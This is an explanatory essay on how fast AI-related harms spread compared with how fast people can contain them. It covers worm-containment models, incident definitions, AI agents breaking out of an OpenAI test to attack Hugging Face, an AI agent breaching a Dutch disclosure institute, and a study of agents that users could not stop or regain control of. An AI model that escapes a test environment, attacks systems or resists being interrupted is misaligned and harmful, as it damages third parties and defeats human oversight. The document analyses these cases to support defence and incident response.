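# How fast AI failures spread and how fast people can stop them

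## The question and the terms it needs

On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices, already down more than 4% from the previous day's close, fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. In early 2020 the virus that causes COVID-19 spread around Seattle for four to six weeks before anyone detected it in a person who had not travelled. Bedford, Greninger and colleagues worked this out from viral genomes in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington State* (2020).

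Accidents involving artificial intelligence could spread quickly or slowly, since AI has uses in fast domains, such as trading and computer networks, and in slow ones, such as biology. It is natural to worry first that the fast domains, where harm spreads at machine speed, will produce the first AI disaster that people fail to contain. People need time to notice a failure and act, and a process that finishes within minutes leaves them very little.

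The two cases fit the claim badly. The market fall happened thousands of times faster than the outbreak, but it was over within the hour. By 25 March, Washington State had reported 2,580 confirmed cases and 132 deaths from the virus. Two cases prove little, and neither was an AI disaster, but they suggest that the time people take to stop a harm matters as much as its speed.

### Trigger, doubling time, response time

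This section uses an invented example to define its terms. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. At 9:00 one morning, a worm starts spreading from one computer in a large company's offices, and the number of infected computers doubles every ten minutes. Staff notice at 10:00 and start trying to stop it. At 11:00 they cut the network connections.

- Trigger: the event after which harm grows without further human action. Here it is the first copy, at 9:00.
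- Doubling time: the time in which the harm, or the number of affected machines or people, doubles. Here it is ten minutes.
- Response time: the time from the trigger until a measure that stops further harm takes effect, including detection, diagnosis, decision and action. Here it is two hours, although the staff knew of the problem for only one of them.
- Uncontained: describes harm that keeps growing after those responsible have begun trying to stop it. The worm is uncontained from 10:00 to 11:00.
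- Contained: describes harm that has stopped growing because a measure took effect. The worm is contained from 11:00, though thousands of computers still need repair.

Containing a failure is therefore much less than fixing it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. When they ask whether harm is reversible, they treat containment as the first of four layers, followed by restoring control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society.

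"Uncontained" is also a matter of degree, because almost any harm keeps growing briefly after people start to fight it. An hour of uncontained harm in one company is a nuisance, but the claim is that harm will stay uncontained long enough to become a disaster.

Doublings before response is the number of times the harm doubles before something stops it. It equals the response time divided by the doubling time. For the worm, that is 120 minutes divided by 10 minutes, or 12 doublings, enough to turn one infected computer into 4,096. For the Seattle outbreak, Bedford and colleagues estimated a median doubling time of 3.4 days, so the four to six weeks before detection alone held about 8 to 12 doublings. By this measure, the two-hour emergency and the month-long one are nearly equal. The comparison is rough, because the same team also simulated the outbreak with a slower doubling time of 6.1 days,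 which would give only 5 to 7 doublings.

Some harms have no trigger. Gomez and colleagues use the phrase "standing conditions" for harms that go on at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Their example is psychological harm from chatbots, for which they cite OpenAI's figure of about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because nobody can say when such a harm began, it has no response time in the sense above. These harms may matter as much as any other, but claims about what spreads faster than people can contain it mostly don't apply to them.

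### What counts as an AI disaster

The most developed vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out a nested series of draft definitions.

An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: injury or damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

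A serious AI incident is one that causes a death, serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

The top grade, an AI disaster, is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" without outside help. Perset and Aranda add that its effects can be immediate and local, or widespread and long-lasting.

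Events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, including near misses, go under a separate heading as AI hazards.

In July 2026, AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions, with little or no approval of each step) broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Globaia's *Already Happening*, a curated list of AI harms, classifies the event as an incident rather than a hazard under the OECD's terms, because the agents compromised real systems. It is debatable whether the incident was serious, but it was not a disaster in any ordinary sense, since no community lost the ability to function.

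The OECD's series doesn't refer to speed. Perset and Aranda took their idea of disaster partly from the United Nations, and UNDRR's *Definition* of a disaster, from the terminology of the UN's disaster risk office, covers both slow-onset disasters, such as epidemics, and sudden ones, such as failures of critical infrastructure. The series doesn't refer to containment either, so an "uncontained AI disaster" has to pass one test for the size of the harm and another for whether the harm keeps growing after people have tried to stop it. A worm that nobody manages to remove but that does little damage passes only the second test, while an explosion that instantly wrecks a town passes only the first.

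The size requirement is loose. "Testing" a society's capacity to cope is a much lower bar than exceeding it, and Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious. Laws can be more exact. California's SB 53, which Gomez and colleagues cite, sets thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. But exact thresholds leave out harm that falls below them, so a breach that harms 10,000 people might not count.

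The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept the 2024 wording for incidents and hazards and built 29 reporting criteria on it. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July of that year. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts of an event and still disagree about whether it was the first AI disaster.

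### Three ways for harm to grow

Doubling time is a useful measure for harm that copies itself. Harm can also grow in at least two other ways, and an hour's delay adds a different amount of harm in each.

In copying, each case makes more cases, as with a virus or a worm. If there are H₀ cases at the start and the doubling time is T, then after a time t there are

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T).

A further delay of length d multiplies the total by 2^(d/T). The harm this adds is proportional to the harm already done, so the last hour of a slow response adds far more than the first. This continues until saturation, the point at which growth slows because few vulnerable targets are left.

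In a cascade, each part of a system reacts to a disturbance in a way that enlarges it for the others. For example, a falling price leads trading programs to sell, and their selling pushes the price down further. A cascade has no fixed doubling time. It runs until the parts stop reacting or something interrupts it, which can happen very soon. FOW's trade-press article *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that on 6 May 2010 a widely traded futures contract on American shares fell 5% within four and a half minutes. An automatic stop, meaning a rule or device that halts a process without waiting for a person, then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices steadied afterwards. A response to a cascade does little good unless it comes before the cascade has run through the system. After that, the damage is much the same an hour later as a day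 later, unless it sets off something new.

The third pattern has no feedback. One automated system does harm at a steady high rate, so the total is the rate multiplied by the time: H(t) = r × t. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. At that rate, it would produce about 160,000 images in a day. Each hour of delay adds as much harm as the hour before it. The doubling time keeps getting longer, because a total that took ten days to build up needs another ten to double.

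Suppose a response is delayed, so that it takes effect after two hours instead of one. In the extra hour, the worm in the example spreads from 64 computers to 4,096. The image generator, still at its peak rate, makes another 6,700 images, doubling its total. The delay makes no difference to a cascade that ended after five minutes. In an outbreak that doubles every 3.4 days, the extra hour adds less than 1% to the number of infections, although a week's delay would multiply that number by about four.

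One failure can combine these patterns. A worm that copies itself might start a cascade by disabling machines that others depend on, while its surviving copies send junk messages at a steady rate. The part to look at is then whichever is growing fastest when the response arrives.

### Speed, severity, frequency and progress

How fast a harm spreads does not determine how severe it is. The market crash was fast and largely reversed itself, while the Black Death spread at the pace of medieval travel and killed a third of Europe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the Black Death as an example of a catastrophic risk, its term for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. It ranks existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential, above catastrophic ones. Neither category depends on how long the harm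 takes, and neither does the usual formula for risk, which the OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, with scope and reversibility as further dimensions of harm.

Speed can still make a failure more severe, because small harms can pile up before anyone steps in. Gomez and colleagues rate a single deepfake image 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but judge that the pattern across millions of images reaches 4 or 5. Their scale handled this case poorly, because the images did not reach level 4 in any one category of harm. The severity rating of a fast stream of small harms therefore depends heavily on whether anyone adds them up.

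How often triggers occur is a separate question that matters for a claim about the first disaster. Disaster specialists routinely treat frequency separately. For example, UNDRR's *Definition* (2017) of extensive disaster risk covers events that are frequent but not severe, such as recurring local floods. Suppose one domain has 200 triggers a year, of which people fail to contain one in a thousand, and another has two triggers a year, of which they fail to contain half. The first domain will see an uncontained event about once in five years and the second about once a year. These numbers are made up, but in any domain the expected rate of uncontained disasters is the number of triggers per year, times the share that people fail to contain, times the share of those that grow to the size of a disaster. Speed most directly affects the share that people fail to contain, and that effect depends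 on response time.

The speed at which AI improves is a fourth quantity, and a doubling time for harm is different from a doubling time for AI abilities. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reviewed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and concluded that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many of the harms came from narrow, single-purpose systems. Grey and Segerie argue instead that more capable systems create larger risks. Both can be right, because Hoffmann studied harms that had already happened, while Grey and Segerie were mostly looking ahead. Hoffmann acknowledges that her evidence is limited because the database relies on journalists, who favour striking stories. Her study also appeared nine months before the Hugging Face attack, which came out of a test of the most advanced hacking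 abilities OpenAI could get from its agents. Better AI could make harm spread faster or set off more triggers, but it could also shorten the response time if it gives the people watching a network better software for spotting trouble.

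## How response time decides whether growth is contained

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software, for which Microsoft had published a repair 23 days earlier. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) measured the outbreak by monitoring a large block of internet addresses that had no vulnerable machines. Infected machines tried to spread the worm by sending probes to other addresses, and enough probes reached the empty block to show which machines were infected. At its peak, the worm infected about 2,000 more computers every minute.

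During the day people cleaned, repaired and disconnected many infected machines, but the total kept rising for hours, so the outbreak was not contained. It ended at midnight only because the program's author had written it to stop copying itself then.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues point out in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that repairs come too late to stop an outbreak like this one. Writing and testing a security update takes days, and after Code Red it took sixteen days for most vulnerable machines to be fixed. Blocking the worm's traffic without fixing the flaw is quicker. Moore and colleagues used a model from epidemiology to find out how soon blocking would have to start.

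### A model of copying

Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and i the fraction of them that have the worm. Each infected machine sends r probes a second to addresses picked at random. The internet's address system had 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, so a probe finds a vulnerable machine with probability N/2^32. An infected machine therefore reaches, on average,

β = rN/2^32

vulnerable machines a second. Some of these already have the worm, and only the remaining fraction, 1 − i, can become new infections. Multiplying by the fraction already infected gives the growth of the whole outbreak:

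di/dt = βi(1 − i).

To solve this, move everything containing i to the left, which gives di/(i(1 − i)) = β dt. Integrating both sides gives ln(i/(1 − i)) = β(t − m), where m is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines have the worm. Rearranged, this is

i(t) = e^(β(t − m)) / (1 + e^(β(t − m))).

The curve is S-shaped. It climbs slowly at first and steeply around the midpoint, then flattens as the worm runs out of targets. The equation before it is easier to use because it shows that the ratio of infected to uninfected machines, i/(1 − i), doubles at a constant pace throughout. The doubling time is T = ln 2/β, or about 0.693/β.

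Early in the outbreak almost every machine is uninfected, so the number of infected machines doubles at the same pace as the ratio. If the worm starts on one machine and a response stops it completely after a time R, the number of infected machines is about 2^(R/T), where R/T is the number of doublings before the response. This approximation holds until saturation.

For Code Red, Moore and colleagues assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second from each infected machine, close to the measured rate of about 11. About one probe in 11,930 then finds a target, so an infected machine takes 1,193 seconds (1/β), or just under 20 minutes, to infect another. The doubling time is shorter, about 14 minutes (0.693/β), because each newly infected machine starts probing at once.

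Here is what different response times would mean for a worm that starts on one machine:

- After two hours there have been 8.7 doublings, and about 420 machines have the worm, or 0.1% of the vulnerable ones.
- After three hours there have been 13 doublings, and about 8,500 machines have it.
- After four hours 2^(R/T) gives about 175,000 machines, but the S-shaped curve gives about 118,000, because many probes now hit machines that already have the worm.
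- After six hours 2^(R/T) gives 73 million, about 200 times the number of vulnerable machines. In fact nearly all 360,000 have the worm and growth is over.

It takes only 18.5 doublings to get from one machine to 360,000.

The real Code Red spread more slowly than this simulated worm. CAIDA, the internet-measurement group in San Diego where Moore and Shannon worked, puts its doubling time at about 37 minutes. Its observed peak of about 2,000 new infections a minute also suggests slower growth, since the model's peak is about 4,500. One possible reason for the difference is that 360,000 is the total infected over a whole day. Moore, Shannon and claffy suspected that many infected machines were office desktops whose owners switched them off in the evening, so there may have been fewer targets at any one time. If 37 minutes is right, every time limit below would be about 2.7 times as long for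 the real Code Red. The limits come from a simulated worm, so they are better evidence of how response time and growth interact than of exactly how many minutes people had in July 2001.

### Blocking machines or filtering messages

Moore and colleagues simulated two ways of blocking a worm. With address blocking, computers reject all traffic from machines listed as infected. With content filtering, they reject any message that contains the worm's recognisable pattern, whichever machine sends it.

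In the simulations, any probe that reaches a vulnerable machine infects it immediately. The block then takes effect on every other participating computer after a fixed delay, which covers detecting the infection, spreading the news and switching on the block. In the idealised version, every computer on the internet takes part. Moore and colleagues called a block completely effective if no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours. They chose 24 hours as a fair lower bound on the time that motivated specialists need to produce and distribute a cure. CAIDA's slides on the work describe it as a reasonable estimate for a wide-scale human response.

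Moore and colleagues reported the 95th percentile of at least 100 simulated outbreaks, because a defence built for the average outbreak would fail regularly. A worm that happens to hit several vulnerable machines in its first few minutes gets a head start that it never loses. In 100 simulations without any block, the worm had reached an average of 55% of its targets after four hours, but the 95th percentile was 80%.

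Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, found almost no variation of this kind across 100 runs, which never differed by more than 0.227% of the population. But their worm started on ten machines, and early in each run every infected machine took nearly the same time to find its next target, which removes most of the randomness. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, agree with Moore and colleagues that the early phase varies a great deal and that models of the average outbreak don't capture this variation.

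Against the simulated Code Red, address blocking was completely effective if the delay was under 20 minutes, and content filtering if it was under two hours.

The 20-minute limit matches the time one machine takes to infect another because address blocking has to deal with each machine separately. A newly infected machine can probe freely until its own address reaches the list, and in a delay of length D it infects βD others on average. If D is under 20 minutes, that is less than one, so each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If D is over 20 minutes, each machine infects more than one other before it is blocked, and the outbreak grows even though every infected machine ends up on the list.

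Sellke and colleagues reached the same threshold by calculating how many probes each machine could make, regardless of time, without the outbreak growing. For Code Red the limit was 11,930 probes, which takes 20 minutes at 10 probes a second. With a cap below that limit, at 10,000 probes per machine, they calculated a 99% chance that the worm reaches fewer than 360 machines in total.

If the delay is only a little over 20 minutes, the outbreak fades before the worm reaches every vulnerable machine, because as targets run out, each infected machine again infects fewer than one other on average. The standard epidemiological equation for the final size of an outbreak, z = 1 − e^(−βDz), gives a final infected share z of just under 60% for a delay of 30 minutes. Moore and colleagues' claim that the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine with any delay over 20 minutes is therefore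 too strong for delays near that limit. For a delay of two hours, the claim is right for practical purposes, since the final share is above 99%.

Content filtering gives defenders six times as long because they need only one warning. Once computers can recognise the worm, they can refuse it from every infected machine, including those nobody has identified. There is therefore only one delay, which starts at the first infection and is the whole response time. The time limit depends on how many doublings people can tolerate before filtering starts. Two hours allows 8.7 doublings on average, which leaves a margin for runs in which the worm spreads faster than average before the total reaches 1%, or 3,600 machines.

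### Faster worms

Probing ten times as fast cuts the doubling time to one-tenth. If containment depends on how many doublings occur before the response, the time available to respond should also fall to one-tenth, and in the simulations it did.

At 100 probes a second, content filtering had to start within 18 minutes to keep the worm to 10% of vulnerable machines. Address blocking had to act within 3 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. For the original 10 probes a second, the CAIDA slides give a limit of 3 hours for filtering to keep the worm to 10%.

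| Probes per second | Doubling time | Latest start for a filter | Doublings before response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 3 hours | 13 |
| 100 | 83 seconds | 18 minutes | 13 |
| 1,000 | 8 seconds | 2 minutes | 14.5 |

The last two columns show that a hundredfold change in speed barely alters the number of doublings a defence can afford. The small rise in the bottom row probably comes from rounding, since 13 doublings would take 108 seconds. (Moore and colleagues attach the 18-minute limit to 10% infection in one passage and to 1% in another. The first fits better, because a tenth of the two-hour limit for 1% is only 12 minutes.)

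Moore and colleagues sort the outcomes into three regions. A worm is "well contained" if it has reached under 10% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, "partially contained" between 10% and 90%, and "uncontained" above 90%. They call the dividing lines arbitrary. "Uncontained" can also mean that harm keeps growing after people begin trying to stop it. By that definition, a worm that spread for two hours while engineers fought it was uncontained for those two hours, but if it stopped at 8% of vulnerable machines, it would count as well contained on their chart.

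The 10% and 90% thresholds are arbitrary, but the time between them is short wherever one sets them. The ratio of infected to uninfected machines rises from 1:9 at 10% infection to 9:1 at 90%, an 81-fold change, or 6.3 doublings. The simulated Code Red worm, starting on one machine, takes about three and a half hours to reach 10% and another hour and a half to reach 90%. At 1,000 probes a second, going from 10% to 90% takes less than a minute. A response to a fast worm will therefore usually either succeed or fail almost completely.

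Defenders can lengthen the doubling time, because β depends on the number of vulnerable machines and on how fast each one probes. Repairing half the vulnerable machines in advance doubles the doubling time, and with it the time available to respond. Moore and colleagues also discuss a proposal to limit how often any computer may contact new machines. If everyone adopted it, it could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, although growth would still be exponential. Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2006) analysed several strategies and concluded that the most promising one, which combined protection in advance with a fast reaction, could work even against the fastest worms.

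### Why a nearly complete block can fail

All the limits so far assume that the whole internet applies the filter. For a more realistic test, Moore and colleagues used routing records for the day of the Code Red outbreak to build a model of the internet with 11,582 separately run networks. They placed 338,652 of the machines that Code Red had infected in the networks they belonged to.

They then compared two partial defences. In one, some networks filter traffic at their own customers' borders. In the other, the largest internet providers filter everything that crosses their equipment, including traffic between other networks. Against Code Red, with a two-hour response time, filters on the customers of 75% of networks still let the worm reach more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines, while filters at the 40 largest providers kept it below 5%. Most internet paths run through a few big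 providers, so a small number of them can block far more of the worm's traffic than thousands of customer networks can.

Even a defence at the 100 largest providers failed to contain faster worms. Moore and colleagues say that these providers block 99.7% of the paths among machines, but their own figures give 99.7% for paths between networks and 98.9% for those between individual machines. When a worm sent 100 probes a second, the defence could not keep infections below 18% of vulnerable machines, even if it reacted in less than a second. It could limit infections to 1% only if the worm sent 30 probes a second or fewer.

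A filter with gaps slows a worm's growth but doesn't stop it. If 1.1% of probes still get through, the worm grows at about one-ninetieth of its former rate, so its doubling time is about 90 times as long. For Code Red, the doubling time rises from 14 minutes to about 21 hours, so infections double roughly once more in the day. For a worm ten times as fast, the doubling time is about two hours, so even with the filter in place from the start, infections can double 11 or 12 times in a day, turning one infected machine into almost 3,000.

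The simulated figure was much worse, at 18% of the vulnerable machines, or about 60,000. Some of the difference comes from reporting the 95th percentile. Much of the rest is probably due to clustering. Machines inside the same network can reach each other without crossing any provider's filter, so the unfiltered paths are concentrated where the worm can spread quickly. Even when every network in the model filtered its traffic, 0.7% of the paths between machines stayed open.

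Response time runs until a measure stops further harm. A block with gaps doesn't do that, so response time continues until people have repaired the machines or closed the gaps. The 24-hour cutoff leaves out some of the growth during this longer wait. With a doubling time of 21 hours, a worm as slow as Code Red looks harmless after a day. But over the sixteen days that most machines took to lose the flaw in 2001, it could double about 18 times, enough to reach most of its targets if nobody repaired anything.

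### Where the model fits badly

The formula for β assumes that worms choose targets at random from the whole internet. A first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July 2001, a week before the big outbreak. It exploited the same flaw, but because of a programming choice every copy tried the same addresses in the same order, so most probes hit machines that were already infected or that the worm could not infect. It spread slowly and did little harm, yet the formula would have given both versions the same doubling time. The formula can also underestimate a worm's speed, because some later worms favoured addresses close to the infected machine, where similar software is more likely. Moore and colleagues suggest adjusting β for these cases, which works only after someone has measured the worm.

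A constant β is also too simple. Zou and colleagues built a model in which people clean and repair machines during the outbreak and the worm's own traffic clogs the network. They estimated that Code Red had reached only about 60% of the vulnerable machines online by 19:00 UTC, whereas the simple model implied nearly all of them. They conclude that the simple model always overestimates a worm's spread. This error matters a lot for estimates of total damage, but much less for the time limits above, which depend on growth in the early hours, before congestion and repairs have had much effect.

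The simulated worm also never changes in response to the defence. Content filtering works because every copy looks alike. If an attacker writes a worm whose copies all differ, each warning identifies only one copy, and Moore and colleagues note that filtering then does no better than address blocking. For a worm with Code Red's speed, the time available to respond drops from two hours to 20 minutes. The real Code Red was unusually weak. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, point out that it did no significant damage to infected machines, it had a preset stopping time, and its planned attack on the White House website was trivially easy to disable. They warned against expecting such weaknesses in future attacks.

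The largest gap in the calculation concerns harms that don't copy themselves, because it assumes that each existing case produces new cases at a steady rate. In a market cascade, sellers react to a shared price, so there is no rate of contact between sellers for β to measure. A system that does harm at a constant rate also has no tipping point like the 20-minute limit, where a slightly slower response turns a small outbreak into a large one.

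## What a human response consists of, and how long it takes

In their worm simulations, Moore and colleagues used a single fixed delay for the time defenders took to detect an infection, spread the news and switch on a block. Real organisations respond in steps, and they can be quick at one and very slow at another. People have to notice the problem, understand it well enough to choose a remedy, find someone with the authority to order it, and carry it out. Harm then continues until the remedy takes effect.

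The steps can overlap. A technician may unplug a machine before anyone understands the attack, and investigators may still be working out what happened weeks after the damage has stopped. Response time includes only the work that has to be done before the remedy.

### An attack on a Dutch institute

On 21 September 2026 an AI agent broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), whose mostly volunteer researchers look for security flaws and warn the owners of affected systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), the agent used two flaws in DIVD's helpdesk software, Zammad, that had no fix. DIVD says this gave the attackers full control of the machine within seconds. They then reached other services and copied data. DIVD's staff stopped them from going deeper, helped by the separation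 between parts of its network, but conceded that some damage had already been done.

The defenders had several advantages. They were security specialists, and they described the attack as "loud and very very messy". The agent chose each step on its own, immediately after the last one, but it made obvious mistakes, and its long explanatory comments made the investigators' work easier. It still took data. Nobody has established whether it was part of a larger attack or whether, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it came from a test.

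It is harder to say how long the response took. DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident response team, lists 22 September, the day after the break-in, as the start of its case on the attack. It announced the attack two days later.

The case list and the statements quoted by Help Net Security don't include the hour when staff noticed the agent or the hour when they stopped it. If the team opened its case soon after noticing, detection took at most two days, while the agent took full control of the helpdesk machine in seconds.

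### Where the time goes

Noticing an attack can be the slowest step in the response when systems keep running. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN that AI agents stole data from one of his customers and encrypted the company's entire file system in 14 minutes. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* reports that the systems kept working for a while after the encryption, and that staff noticed nothing for about four and a half hours, until they saw an outage. Kennedy did not name the company, and nobody has independently verified his account.

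The delay can also last for months. In January 2026 attackers exploited flaws in Ivanti software that organisations use to manage their staff's phones. *Ivanti Data Breach*, a timeline by the security company Bright Defense, reports that later forensic work found signs of successful break-ins with the same pattern from mid-August 2025, more than five months before Ivanti disclosed the flaws.

A working alarm doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at it in time. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts reaching security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks, rose 685% between February and June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8%, about one in 17, were real risks. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, finding one real risk takes almost three hours on average. If teams ignore more alerts to shorten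 the queue, they will miss more attacks. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks warned in December 2026 that security teams would have to make structural changes to handle their workload.

Decoys produce better alerts because legitimate users have little reason to open a file of fake passwords. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time in tests by the security company Horizon3, compared with 37% for human hackers. This suggests that defenders may for now notice some AI attackers sooner than human ones. But Horizon3's chief executive warned that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy.

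Understanding an attack often takes days. DIVD opened a separate case on the Zammad flaws on 24 September, three days after the break-in, and needed outside researchers' help to establish how the attackers had got in. On 30 September it was still examining signs of compromise, and it assumed that attackers had reached the systems in question until it could prove otherwise. Responders can act before they fully understand an attack, but they risk shutting down a healthy service or leaving a second way in open. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests that organisations imagine an incident producing more evidence in a weekend than they normally review in a quarter, and estimate how long they would need to produce one coherent timeline from it.

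Finding someone with the authority to act is the most poorly measured step, because accounts of incidents usually include it in the time before the first action. The person who sees an alert often lacks permission to shut down a service that customers depend on, and the person who has it could be asleep. The SANS Institute asks whether anyone would get a call within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Large incidents also involve outside organizations. Within three days, DIVD had reported the attack to the Dutch data protection authority and the national cyber security centre, and had discussed its options with the police.

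Carrying out a decision takes time even when everyone agrees on it. On 30 January 2026 CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, detected an intrusion into the system that manages the European Commission's mobile devices. Bright Defense cites public reports that the intrusion was contained within about nine hours, apparently counted from detection. Some of the work is tedious, such as changing every password and digital key an attacker might have copied. The SANS Institute asks organisations how long this would take them and when they last did it for real.

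The remedy may then be slow to reach the affected machines. After Code Red, sixteen days passed before most of the vulnerable machines had the repair. On 1 October 2026, ten days after the attack on DIVD, Zammad's maker still had no repair for either flaw. DIVD was tracking down exposed systems and advising their owners to move to a newer version, in which one of the flaws was harmless, or to take the software offline. DIVD had stopped the attackers in its own network, but protecting the other systems depended on each owner following that advice.

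### How fast attackers move

Security companies also publish times for attackers. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against intrusions, measures "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first entry into a network and their spread to other machines in it. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a faster case, published by Microsoft on 5 November 2026, in which an AI agent searched public code for leaked passwords and keys and was soon extracting data from a cloud service that protects digital secrets. Over Security's *Attackers Went Agentic First* (2026), on an unofficial news aggregator, repeats a much shorter time from Mandiant, another security company, concerning criminal groups that break into networks and pass their access on to other groups.

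| Source of the figure | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, average for 2025 | First entry | Spread to other machines | 29 minutes |
| Mandiant, median for 2025, in Over Security | First entry | Handover to a second group | 22 seconds |
| Microsoft, one case, in Eurasia Review | Search for leaked passwords and keys | Extraction of secrets | 5 minutes |
| Kennedy, one case, in IBTimes UK | Break-in | Encryption of all files | 14 minutes |

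These times measure different things, so ranking them would be a mistake. Mandiant's 22 seconds is so short because the first group now often installs the second group's software before the handover, and it is a poor guide to how soon anyone does damage. The nine hours that the European Commission reportedly needed is more than 18 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to make a first move to another machine. The number of compromised machines wouldn't necessarily double 18 times in those nine hours, because breakout time covers only the first move and an attacker may not want to spread further.

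CrowdStrike, Mandiant, Microsoft and Kennedy all sell security products or services, and alarming numbers help their sales. The attacks they see are also not a representative sample, and average breakout times leave out intruders who never get beyond the first machine. In tests by another security company, Ensign InfoSecurity, all ten AI models broke into the test system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. The Straits Times reports that Ensign published these results in August 2026, and newer models may be more reliable. Eurasia Review also mentions an attack campaign against East Asian universities, which Amazon reported, in which some long attempts failed.

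Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has nothing to sell, supports the general trend. According to Eurasia Review, the centre said on 24 November 2026 that attacks using AI had become markedly more common since September. The attackers often relied on well-known weaknesses, but they could now exploit them faster, more persistently and more cheaply. The centre's finding doesn't include an average time, and Eurasia Review points out that the five minutes in Microsoft's case is one observation, not a statistic. Still, that case shows that a team can meet a five-minute target for acknowledging alerts and begin its investigation after the secrets have been stolen.

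Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They write this gap as a subtraction but admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Response times and attack times cover much less of this problem, but both are measured in minutes, so people can compare them. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that AI can become hard to control without surpassing humans in every field, and DIVD's clumsy intruder is a small example.

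### When the AI agent is one's own

DIVD's staff were looking for intruders, but when an AI agent fails at a task, the person who has to respond is often the user who assigned it, and that user may be doing something else at the time.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 failures in interactions between people and AI agents. They searched the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, the collections' own "agentic" label, and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They checked each one against the news reports behind it and rejected 255 because the system was not an agent, it had caused no actual harm, or the harm did not arise between the agent and the people dealing with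 it.

They then sorted the cases into 12 kinds of failure, and one case could belong to several kinds. They also classed 453 cases as low autonomy, where the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or watched.

In 152 cases, or 22%, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. For example, an agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check backwards, so it admitted people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went live with the mistake, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Of the 152 cases, 114 involved low autonomy, typically with an output that looked correct. Taking part in every step therefore didn't protect users from errors they couldn't recognise.

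In 60 cases, or 9%, people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. Of these, 54 involved high autonomy. This happened in 22% of all high-autonomy cases and about 1% of low-autonomy ones. In another 42 cases, which may overlap with the others, people tried to stop the agent or hand over to a human but failed to regain control.

Wang and colleagues warn that these counts describe reported cases, not how often agents fail in use, and they draw no conclusions from differences in their size. Journalists are more likely to write about a deleted database than about an agent that someone stopped in time, which would inflate the share of late interventions. The count of undetected errors is biased low, because an error that nobody ever discovers can't enter a database. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found 23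 that belonged in the study. At that rate they missed roughly 230, so the 695 are about three-quarters of the relevant cases in the two collections. All 23 fitted the existing 12 kinds of failure, which suggests that the categories are more reliable than the percentages.

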